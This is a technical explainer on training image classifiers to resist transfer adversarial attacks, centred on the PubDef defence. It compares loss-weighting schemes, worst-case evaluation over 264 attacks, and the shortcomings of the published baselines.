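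Average success rates can also hide a dangerous source. For a typical pair of detectors, the two attacks succeeded 7.2% and 19.5% of the time. Mamede and colleagues then let the attacker use the best source and attack for each image, excluding sources with the target's architecture or its complete training data, and the success rate was 64.5%. Part of the increase comes from choosing image by image, which PubDef's attacker can't easily do. Still, a defender who runs the swap test should look at each source separately rather than at the group average. For a deepfake detector, the list of sources should probably also include models that share the target's architecture, pretraining or data, if any are public.

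## Uniform, worst-case or adaptive weights

After choosing the source models, the defender must set the weights π in the mixture loss. PubDef uses uniform weights by default, but Sitawarin and colleagues compared six weighting schemes, and other researchers have proposed more. On image classifiers, better weights have usually raised worst-case accuracy by a point or two, whereas leaving out a group of source models could lower it by 30 points. But in a few experiments uniform weights did much worse than other weights, and those cases suggest when a defender should worry about the weights.

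### How each scheme sets the weights

Let L_i be the current model's loss on images altered by attack i, and let n be the number of attacks. Averaging uses every attack at every step, with equal weights:

$$L_{clean} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i$$

On the two CIFAR datasets, PubDef uses random sampling, which draws one attack i uniformly at each step and trains on L_clean + L_i. The updates are noisier than with averaging, but they take two gradient calculations per image instead of n + 1.

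Top-k training concentrates on the attacks that are currently doing the most damage. At each step, the defender computes the loss under every attack, gives the k highest a weight of 1/k each, and ignores the others:

$$L_{clean} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} L_i$$

With k = 1, this is worst-case training. (Sitawarin and colleagues describe picking the k attacks for a whole batch, but their printed formula for k = 1 picks a separate attack for each image.)

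Dynamic weights are a smoother version of the same idea. The defender keeps a running average μ_i of the loss under each attack and sets the weights in proportion to it:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu_i + \alpha L_i, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

The constant α controls how quickly old losses fade. In the paper's text, a second version uses the error rate instead of the loss, but the printed formula averages the accuracy.

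Whether the weights follow the error rates or the accuracies matters to anyone reproducing the method. The four accuracies of PubDef's mixture-trained model are 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Weights proportional to the error rates would be 16%, 42%, 24% and 18%, with the most damaging attack weighted most heavily. Weights proportional to the accuracies would be 25.5%, 24.0%, 25.1% and 25.4%, which is almost uniform and slightly favours the attack that is easiest to defend against. The researchers probably intended the error rate, but a defender should check the released code before relying on the results for this version.

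The one-weight example from earlier sections, with losses of t² under Attack 1 and 4(t − 1)² under Attack 2, shows how the schemes differ:

| Scheme | Weight on Attack 1 | Resulting model | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | t = 0.80 | 0.640 |
| Proportional to loss | 0.61 | t = 0.716 | 0.513 |
| Worst attack only | 0.67 on average | t ≈ 0.667 | about 0.444 |

Worst-case training keeps switching between the attacks, so its weights never settle. Attack 1 has the higher loss when t is above 2/3, so training lowers t until it falls below 2/3, where training on Attack 2 raises it. Near 2/3, an update on Attack 2 moves t twice as far as an update on Attack 1, so training uses Attack 1 about two thirds of the time. A weight of two thirds on Attack 1 also produces the best single model. With a large learning rate, however, t keeps jumping around 2/3.

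Loss-proportional weights are a compromise between uniform and worst-case weights. The derivative of L_i² is 2L_i times the derivative of L_i, so weighting each attack by its loss leads to the same model as minimising the sum of the squared losses (ignoring the clean loss and the delay in the running average). Squaring penalises a high loss more than averaging does, but less than minimising only the largest loss.

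Both adaptive schemes can waste effort on an attack that does heavy damage whatever the defender does. In the earlier example of such an attack, the losses were t² and 2 + (t − 1)²:

| Scheme | Loss under Attack 1 | Loss under Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Proportional to loss | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| Worst attack only | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Worst-case training minimises the worst loss here, but it quadruples the loss under Attack 1 to reduce the loss under Attack 2 by a ninth. A defender who is sure that the attacker will choose Attack 2 should accept that trade-off, but one who isn't sure may prefer uniform weights.

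### Six schemes on three datasets

Sitawarin and colleagues trained a model with each scheme and tested it against all 264 attack strategies:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 worst | CIFAR-100 worst | ImageNet worst | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 clean | ImageNet clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 88.6 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| Averaging | 86.8 | 50.3 | 62.3 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
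| Top 1 | 87.0 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 95.3 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| Top 2 | 86.1 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 95.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Error-based weights | 88.9 | 51.5 | 62.8 | 95.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Loss-based weights | 88.4 | 51.1 | 63.0 | 95.6 | 73.8 | 78.6 |

Random sampling had the highest clean accuracy on every dataset, with a lead of two points on CIFAR-100. Error-based weights had slightly higher worst-case accuracy than random sampling on CIFAR-10, and four of the other five schemes did on CIFAR-100. The researchers' conclusion that random sampling gives the best results on the two CIFAR datasets therefore holds only if clean accuracy counts too.

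Random sampling and averaging both weight all attacks equally, yet their worst-case accuracies differ by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on ImageNet, and the method that does better on one dataset does worse on the other. So much of the variation in the table comes from something other than the weights. The fairest test of adaptive weights is against averaging, since both use every attack at every step. The results have no error bars, but adaptive weights beat averaging on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

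Random sampling may do poorly on ImageNet because training is shorter. With three source models and 50 epochs, the network trains on each image under each attack about 17 times, compared with 50 times on CIFAR-10, where there are four sources and 200 epochs. Averaging on ImageNet also uses each image under each attack 50 times, but takes twice as much computation in the training loop (about 18T instead of 9T, where T is the time for one epoch of ordinary adversarial training). Random sampling for 100 epochs would have taken as much computation as averaging for 50, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

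Worst-case training had the lowest worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, which is odd because it targets the worst attack directly. One likely reason is that the weights cover only the three or four attacks in the training set, while the most damaging of the 264 attacks is often one the defender never trained on. Concentrating on a single training attack probably teaches the network less that helps against the others.

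Sitawarin and colleagues used the same 264 attacks to compare the schemes and to report PubDef's final accuracy, so the reported figures are slightly optimistic. The choice of scheme also explains why the paper gives two figures for ImageNet. The abstract's 62% matches averaging, while the 63.0% in the main results table matches loss-based weights.

### Where uniform weights lost badly

Chen and colleagues' algorithm trains repeatedly, giving more weight to whatever did the most damage to the earlier models. They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using image corruptions in place of attacks. Like PubDef's stored attack images, the corruptions don't depend on the model being trained.

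Each of four sets contained the original images and three altered versions. The Background set added a grey, graded or checkerboard background. The Shrink set squeezed the digit by 25% along one or both axes, and the Pixel set made small random changes in brightness. The Mixed set took one corruption from each of the others. In each run, the researchers trained 50 small networks and measured their average loss under the most damaging version in the set, so lower numbers are better:

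| | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Specialists in equal shares | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Uniform mixture, one version per image | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Adaptive weights, one version per image | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Adaptive weights, all versions of each image | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Uniform training did far better than any specialist on three of the four sets, much as it did on CIFAR-10. (The researchers split the specialists equally instead of solving for their equilibrium, so the second row understates what randomising could achieve.)

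The third and fourth rows differ only in their weights. Adaptive weights lowered the worst loss by 33% on the Background set, 15% on Shrink, 7% on Mixed and 1% on Pixel. This makes sense because the Pixel corruptions are mild and similar to one another, while a checkerboard is much harder to read through than a plain grey tint. In the last row, the network was also trained on every version of every image. There is no uniform baseline trained that way, so it is unclear how much of the further improvement depends on the weights.

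These networks were weak, so the experiment is only limited evidence about PubDef. Each trained on 500 batches of 100 images, less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so a loss of 2.06 is not much better than guessing. Averaging the predictions of all 50 adaptive networks lowered the loss on the Background set from 1.31 to 0.34. Longer training might have closed some of the gap between uniform and adaptive weights.

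The weights settled on a similar distribution in every run, which suggests that a defender could find good weights once and reuse them. The weights settled faster and the loss was lower when Chen and colleagues used a step size almost five times larger than the one in their theorem.

Uniform weights did even worse on a problem with no neural network. The task was to pick two people in a network of 100 so that a message starting with them would reach as many others as possible. The researchers generated many random versions of the network and scored each method on the version where it did worst. The pair chosen with uniform weights reached 3.1 people, while the adaptive method, which draws its pair from a list of 200, reached 36.3 on average.

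However, a simpler method reached 22.0. It randomly varied the uniform weights, found the best pair for each set of weights, and picked one of these pairs at random. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having many solutions to choose from, and the rest from better weights. When a uniform mixture does this badly, a defender should suspect that no single solution is good enough.

### Learned weights

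In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, an early version of *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, the attacker chooses the weights during training. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|w - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

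where L_i is the loss after the attacker has also chosen the most damaging perturbation of type i. The last term penalises weights that stray from uniform. Without it, the attacker would always put all the weight on one attack, which makes training unstable.

The effect of γ is easiest to see by solving for w. As long as no weight would be negative, the attacker's best choice is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\gamma}$$

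where L̄ is the average loss over the attacks. A very large γ gives averaging, and a γ close to zero gives worst-case training. With two attacks and γ = 4, the value in these experiments, a loss difference of 1 changes the weights only from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.625 and 0.375. The losses would have to differ by 4 before one attack got all the weight. In practice, the researchers update w by gradient steps and don't solve for it exactly.

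They trained networks on MNIST against two types of perturbation. One was an ℓ∞ perturbation with a budget of 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other was an ℓ2 perturbation whose budget varied between runs. The table gives the accuracy of a small fully connected network when the attacker uses the more damaging type on each image:

| ℓ2 budget | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on ℓ2 only | Averaging | Learned weights |
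|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 11.7% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| 1.0 | 78.0% | 34.7% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
| 2.0 | 66.3% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| 2.5 | 49.4% | 67.7% | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| 3.0 | 31.2% | 57.8% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Learned weights beat averaging at every budget, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. On a small convolutional network, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 1.5 points. Both mixed schemes beat the two specialists only at a budget of 2.0, where the two attacks were about equally strong. At the other five budgets, the better specialist beat both mixed schemes, and the same was true on the convolutional network.

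At small ℓ2 budgets, the ℓ2 attack largely overlaps with the ℓ∞ attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that when the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, 99.98% of the images from the ℓ2 attack were also within the ℓ∞ budget. A network trained on the ℓ∞ attack was therefore already prepared for nearly all of them, and time spent on the ℓ2 attack was mostly wasted.

The results at 3.0 are harder to explain. A model trained with learned weights could have matched the ℓ2 specialist by putting all the weight on the ℓ2 attack, but it fell seven points short. The penalty probably kept the weights too close to uniform. A defender who uses this scheme should therefore try more than one value of γ and compare the results with the specialists.

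Mixed training still has some value for a defender who can't predict the attack. At a budget of 3.0, a defender who trained on the wrong single attack would have 31.2% accuracy, compared with 49.5% with averaging.

The same method helped attackers much more than it helped defenders. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for MNIST perturbations that fooled four models at once, learned weights raised the success rate from 48% to 90%. Equal weights had put too little emphasis on the two most robust models. Weights matter most in cases like this, where failing on any one model makes the whole attack fail.

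### When attacks conflict

No choice of weights helps if resisting one attack means failing against another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives an example of this conflict, using two classes and simple random data.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₀, equals y most of the time. Each of d other features is only slightly informative, with mean ηy for a small η and variance 1. A classifier can rely on x₀ or on the sum of the other features. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, that sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time.

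Now let the attacker use either of two perturbations:

- An ℓ∞ perturbation can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04. This is far too little to flip x₀, but it can move the mean of the sum from 200 to −200.
- An ℓ1 perturbation can change the features by up to 2 in total. This is enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum by only 2.

A classifier that uses x₀ resists the ℓ∞ perturbation but fails against the ℓ1 perturbation, while a classifier that uses the sum does the reverse. No combination of the features resists both. When the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example labelled +1, x₀ usually points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The ℓ1 attacker produces the same distribution by reversing x₀ in an example labelled −1. Any answer that is right for one example is wrong for the other, so the error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%.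 Tramèr and Boneh call such perturbations mutually exclusive.

Conflicts between attacks on real images are milder. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several perturbation types usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with models trained and tested on a single type. Training against three types on MNIST did much worse, with 52% accuracy, partly because the network learned to make its gradients misleading. This made the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks look weaker during training than they were. Adaptive weights could make that problem worse, because an attack that looks weak has a low loss and gets less weight. PubDef avoids this problem because its attacks don't use the target's gradients.

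#### Average loss or maximum loss

Tramèr and Boneh compared two training strategies that later work still uses. The "avg" strategy trains on every altered version of an image. The "max" strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss, which it picks separately for each image. The two strategies correspond to different error rates:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i \;\le\; R_{any}$$

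Here R_i is the error rate under attack i, and R_any is the share of images on which at least one attack fools the model. For PubDef's model and its four training attacks, the average R_i is 5.7% and the maximum is 9.6%. R_any is between 9.6% and 22.7%.

The "avg" strategy targets the left side and the "max" strategy targets the right side. Worst-case accuracy in PubDef corresponds to the middle, because PubDef's attacker must use one attack for all images. The "max" strategy trains against a stronger attacker than PubDef assumes, which may be a reason to test it before adopting it.

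Maini, Wong and Kolter then moved the choice of perturbation type inside the attack. At each step of their version of PGD, the attacker tries every type and keeps the step that raises the loss most. This requires the target model's current parameters at every step, so a defender can't prepare the attack images in advance.

### Sampling with a bandit algorithm

Averaging becomes expensive as the list of attacks grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, train on one attack per step but adapt the probabilities as training goes on. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The probability of choosing attack v is proportional to

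$$w_v\left[\exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}\,\right]$$

The defender sets w_v, the importance of attack v. N_v counts how often training has used v, so the square root favours attacks used less often. The first part of the reward R_v measures how quickly the logarithm of the loss under v has been falling, and the second estimates how much training on v has raised or lowered the losses under the other attacks.

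Unlike loss-based weights, this reward depends on the defender's progress. An attack that does heavy damage regardless of the defense has a high loss that hardly changes, so it earns little reward. An attack loses reward if training on it undoes the network's resistance to other attacks.

The researchers fine-tuned adversarially trained networks for ten epochs on 21 white-box attacks. These ranged from the usual ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations to simulated fog, snow and JPEG damage. The scores below are weighted averages over all 21 attacks, from five runs each. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

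| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, fixed probabilities | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| Sampling that favours low accuracy | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 2,391 s |
| Averaging | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| Averaging with conflicting gradients adjusted | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |
| Bandit sampling | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |

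Bandit sampling beat random sampling by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on SVHN. The SVHN difference is about four standard errors, but the other two are less than two, so they could be due to chance. Bandit sampling also had about half a point higher clean accuracy on all three datasets. The extra bookkeeping added only 1% to the training time.

Averaging took 20 times as long as random sampling and did no better on the CIFAR datasets. With stored attack images the ratio would be smaller, about 11 to 1 for 21 attacks, because the defender wouldn't have to generate new attacks at every step. The gradient-adjusting method, PCGrad, finds pairs of attacks whose gradients point in conflicting directions and removes the conflicting part before updating the model. It had the best scores on both CIFAR datasets, so resolving conflicts seems to help at least as much as choosing better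 probabilities.

Favouring the attacks on which the model was least accurate gained at most 0.4 points over random sampling and lost 0.5 to 1.3 points of clean accuracy.

These scores are averages, so they don't show how each method did against its worst attack. A method could ignore the hardest of the 21 attacks and still score well. The experiment is good evidence about how much computation each method needs, but weaker evidence about worst-case accuracy, which is what PubDef's defender cares about.

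The constant α controls how strongly the probabilities follow the reward. On CIFAR-10, the average robust accuracy was 51.7% with α = 1, 51.8% with α = 10 and 50.8% with α = 50. Following the reward too closely was therefore worse than sampling with fixed probabilities. Since α = 1 did almost as well as the recommended α = 10, most of the benefit on this dataset may come from spreading the attacks evenly over time. That would fit the success of Liu and colleagues' schedule for switching between dissimilar source models.

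Wang, Wei and colleagues also measured conflicts between attacks by fine-tuning a network on one attack at a time, for three epochs each, and recording how its accuracy changed under the others. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbations improved accuracy under most of the simulated corruptions, but fine-tuning on most of the corruptions reduced accuracy under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. A defender can use the same test to decide whether a set of attacks needs special weights.

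### A rule for choosing

A defender should start with random sampling from the uniform mixture, since it needs the least compute and had the best clean accuracy in PubDef's tests. If there is only enough compute for a few dozen epochs, averaging is also worth trying. The defender then measures accuracy under each training attack on held-out images.

If training has come close to the best possible average, then by the earlier bounds, better weights can raise the worst of these accuracies by no more than its distance from the average. If that difference is only a point or two, the defender should keep the uniform weights and work on the list of source models instead.

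If the difference is large, the defender should find out why before changing anything. Fine-tuning a copy of the model for a few epochs on the most damaging attack alone gives a quick indication:

| Effect of training on the most damaging attack alone | What to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under that attack rises and the others barely change | Use loss-based or error-based weights, since the attack had too little weight |
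| Accuracy rises under nearly every attack | Train a specialist on that attack and compare it with the mixture, since the attacks may overlap |
| Accuracy under that attack rises and the others fall sharply | Try several weightings or PCGrad, and compare the best result with a random choice among models |
| Accuracy under that attack hardly changes | Keep uniform weights, or try a larger network |

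In the last case, extra weight would mostly lower accuracy under the other attacks. In the third case, the attacks conflict, and the defender should compare the model's worst-case accuracy with the value of the specialists' game. If the game's value is higher, randomising among the specialists is the better defence, as long as the attacker can't make repeated attempts.

The rule is based on separate experiments, most of them on small images, and none tested the rule as a whole. Whichever scheme the defender picks, the final comparison should use attacks that they did not use to choose the weights.

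## Measuring robustness to attacks not used in training

Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef on three or four attacks per dataset, then tested it against 264 attacks, made by pairing each of 24 source models with each of 11 algorithms. They report its accuracy under the most damaging attack.

### The 264 attacks

Half of the source models for each dataset are normally trained and half are robust. They range from small convolutional networks to vision transformers, and Sitawarin and colleagues tried not to pick two with the same architecture or from the same paper. Not all of the models are really public, because the researchers trained one of the CIFAR-10 sources and four of the CIFAR-100 sources themselves.

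All 11 algorithms follow gradients, but they use different techniques to make the attack transfer:

| Technique | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| No special technique, or a different loss or step size | PGD and two AutoPGD variants |
| Momentum, which carries over the direction of earlier steps | 2 |
| Augmentation, such as resizing, shifting or blending the image before computing each gradient | 3 |
| Momentum and augmentation together | 2 |
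| Attacking the network's internal features instead of its final answer | 1 (NA) |

NA doesn't run on one of the source models for each dataset, so the true number of attacks is 263.

An attack algorithm's strength on one dataset does not reliably predict its strength on another. NA was the strongest algorithm on CIFAR-10 but the weakest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. PGD and its momentum version, however, were among the strongest on all three datasets, even though PubDef trains on PGD.

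### Why the score is the worst case

Mixture training lowers the average loss, but a model with a low average loss can still be very vulnerable to some attacks. For example, the CIFAR-10 model trained without a corruption-robust source had 94.9% clean accuracy and 56.9% worst-case accuracy. If all 44 attacks from corruption-robust sources lowered its accuracy to 56.9% and the other 220 did no damage, its average accuracy under attack would be 88.6%, the same as the worst-case accuracy of the full PubDef model. But an attacker who knew about the weakness would use one of the 44 and succeed 43% of the time.

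Adding weak attacks to the test list also raises average accuracy, but adding an attack can never raise worst-case accuracy. However, worst-case accuracy tends to fall as the list grows, so scores from tests with different lists aren't directly comparable.

Sitawarin and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the attacker will pick the most damaging attack, because an attacker can find a good source model with a limited number of queries.

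### Results against the 2023 baselines

The researchers compared PubDef with the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench with the same architecture, and with two defences designed for transfer attacks, DVERGE and TRS. Both of these defences train an ensemble whose members are meant to fail on different attacks. DVERGE trains each member on attacks computed on the others and encourages the members to use different internal features. TRS penalises members whose gradients are large or point in similar directions.

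| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 worst | ImageNet clean | ImageNet worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
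| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

DVERGE's CIFAR-100 result reflects a failure to train, because the method was designed for CIFAR-10. Neither ensemble has an ImageNet result because training either one on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

PubDef had the highest worst-case accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, it led adversarial training by 18 points and TRS by 11.7, so the paper's introduction overstates the result by giving 18 points as the lead over any previous defence.

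Part of PubDef's advantage comes from its higher clean accuracy, since a model that misclassifies an image before the attack usually misclassifies it afterwards too. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. Under the worst attack, PubDef loses 8% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10, 33% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet, while the adversarially trained models lose 19%, 52% and 43%.

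The 63.0% for ImageNet comes from the model trained with loss-based weights. The paper's other figure, 62.3%, is for the equally weighted model.

Ensembles did much worse without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, TRS alone had a worst-case accuracy of 30.1% and DVERGE alone had 33.4%. Sitawarin and colleagues also adapted TRS to this threat model by training one model to have gradients unlike those of the fixed public models, and this version reached 49.9%. Making a model different from the attacker's source models therefore helped, but training on the attacks helped far more.

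#### The baseline among the attacker's sources

The ImageNet comparison has a problem because its adversarially trained baseline, a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, is also one of the 24 source models. An attack computed on that model and then used against it is a white-box attack. The paper's definition of a transfer attack excludes this case, but the researchers don't say that they removed the model from the list when they tested it. With worst-case scoring, this one source would be enough to determine the baseline's result.

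This seems to be what happened. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the same ResNet-50 with 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that RobustBench uses. PubDef reports a very similar figure, 36.2%, under "transfer" attacks. Djilani and colleagues also ran ten real transfer attacks on this model from normally trained source models, and these succeeded only 1.0% to 2.9% of the time.

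Attacks from other robust models would do more damage than that. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, an attack computed on a separately trained copy did 62% as much damage as a white-box attack. At that ratio, the ImageNet baseline would have about 46% accuracy, and PubDef's lead would be 17 points instead of 27. This is a rough estimate, and only a new test without the overlapping source would show the actual lead.

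The CIFAR-100 baseline is also on the attacker's list, so its 32.8% is equally doubtful. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not on the list, so the 19.8-point lead on that dataset is the most reliable of the three.

### How the baselines have moved since 2023

Adversarial training has improved, mainly through larger networks and more data. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images and needs about eight times as much computation per image as PubDef's network. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

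These are white-box scores, so accuracy under transfer attacks should be higher. The 62% ratio gives a crude idea of how much higher:

| | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy | Estimate under transfer attacks | PubDef's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 93.7% | 73.7% | 81% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 75.2% | 42.7% | 55% | 50.8% |

PubDef would probably still win on CIFAR-10, but it might lose on CIFAR-100. Its advantage in clean accuracy has also shrunk, from 10.8 points to 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100.

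The CIFAR-100 leader dates from 2023 and is one of the 24 models on PubDef's source list. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't use it as a baseline because its architecture is larger than PubDef's. Excluding larger architectures is sensible when comparing training methods, but a company choosing a classifier could use the larger network.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. If the perturbation budgets match, that white-box score is higher than PubDef's 63.0% under transfer attacks alone. But PubDef's ResNet-50 has only about 26 million parameters, so a defender who can't run a model 40 times larger still has a reason to consider mixture training. These results don't show how well mixture training would do at the larger size.

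### From seen to unseen attacks

A seen attack is one that PubDef trained on. The other attacks may have a new source model, a new algorithm or both. Sitawarin and colleagues report the lowest accuracy for each combination:

| Source model | Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen (PGD) | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
| Unseen | Seen (PGD) | 90.3% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
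| Seen | Unseen | 90.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| Unseen | Unseen | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

The drop from the first row to the last is 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Each row probably also includes the attacks from the rows above it, since separate sets of attacks would be unlikely to produce so many exactly repeated figures. A repeated figure would then mean that the new attacks did no additional damage.

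On ImageNet, a new algorithm on a familiar source lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, while PGD from a new source lowered it by only 2.0. The most damaging ImageNet attack combined momentum with augmentation and used a normally trained ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target. A defender who trains on ImageNet might therefore gain more from a second algorithm than from a fourth source, although the experiments didn't test this. On CIFAR-10, only attacks with both a new source and a new algorithm did more damage than the training attacks.

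The size of the drop is misleading in two ways. It exaggerates the effect of novelty because it compares accuracy against the worst of four attacks with accuracy against the worst of 264, and the lowest accuracy on a longer list would tend to be lower even if the new attacks were no stronger on average. But it also understates the effect, because PubDef trains on one model from each group, so every unseen source model is similar to one used in training. Leaving out a whole group lowered accuracy by as much as 31.7 points. The 1.7-point drop on CIFAR-10 therefore shows only that PubDef can handle new models from groups it trained on.

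### Do transfer attacks occupy few dimensions?

Training on four attacks protected PubDef against hundreds of others, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect the reason is geometric. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one dimension per pixel value. A white-box attacker can use any point within the budget, but the perturbations that 264 transfer attacks produce for an image can span at most 264 dimensions. If they occupy far fewer, a handful of training attacks might cover most of the space that transfer attacks use.

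The researchers tested this by measuring how similar the perturbations are. The cosine similarity of two perturbations is

$$\cos(\delta_1, \delta_2) = \frac{\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|_2\,\|\delta_2\|_2}$$

The cosine similarity between the changes two attacks make to an image is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.23 means that the two attacks move 61.5% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance.

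| Attacks compared on CIFAR-10 | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Within the ℓ2 group | 0.24 |
| Within the ℓ∞ group | 0.23 |
| Between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups | 0.17 |
| Within the normal group | 0.04 |

They also ran principal component analysis on the perturbations from each group for three randomly chosen images. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction explained about 20% of the variance in each of the three robust groups. About 15 directions explained 90% of the variance in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups.

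The fifteen directions should be compared with 43 rather than 3,072, because each of those groups contains only 44 attacks, which can vary in at most 43 directions. With 44 random perturbations, explaining 90% of the variance would take nearly 40 directions, and the first would explain about 3%, so the attacks do have some structure. Some of it is unsurprising, since the 44 attacks come from four source models, and different algorithms often find similar perturbations on the same model.

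#### Where the explanation falls short

The normal group is the clearest problem. Its attacks have an average similarity of only 0.04, yet PubDef trained against attacks from one normal model and resisted attacks from the other 11. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't explain this. They suggest that the group's attacks may be less alike because it has 12 source models instead of four.

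Counting supports that suggestion. In the normal group, an attack shares its source model with 10 of the other 131 attacks, or 8%. In a group with four models, it shares its source model with 10 of the other 43, or 23%. If attacks from the same source had a similarity of 0.5 and all others had a similarity of 0, the average similarity would be 0.04 in the normal group and 0.12 in a four-model group. But the corruption-robust group also has four models, and its similarity is lower than that of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

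Even a cosine similarity of 0.23 is too low to explain much by itself. Squaring it gives the share of one perturbation's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 5%. Training on one attack from the ℓ∞ group would directly cover only that share of a typical new attack from the same group.

Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't reflect how protection depends on which group the defender trains on. Training on an ℓ2 source protects well against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training on an ℓ∞ source doesn't protect well against attacks from the ℓ2 group. The similarity between the two groups is 0.17 in both cases.

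A simpler explanation may be enough for the normal group, namely that almost any robust model easily resists attacks from normal models. PubDef kept 83.4% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on a normal source, and Djilani and colleagues found that attacks from normal sources barely affected ordinary adversarially trained models.

A more direct test of the hypothesis would measure how much of each unseen attack lies within the directions spanned by the training attacks. If the hypothesis is right, PubDef should be most accurate against the attacks with the largest overlap. The paper doesn't include this test. Its principal component analysis describes the attacks already in each group, so it can't show whether an attack from a new source would fall in the same few dimensions.

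### A checklist for judging a result

1. **Did the test hold out whole groups of source models?** New members of a familiar group are an easier test. The developer should also avoid using the held-out models to choose the training sources, as PubDef's swap test does.

2. **Did it hold out algorithms of different types?** Wang, Ge and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six classes, and PubDef's 11 algorithms come from about three of them. None trains a separate network to generate the perturbations, for example.

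3. **Is the score the worst case, with results for every attack?** Sitawarin and colleagues publish the accuracy for each pair of source and algorithm, so a reader can see whether one attack or a whole group is responsible for a low score.

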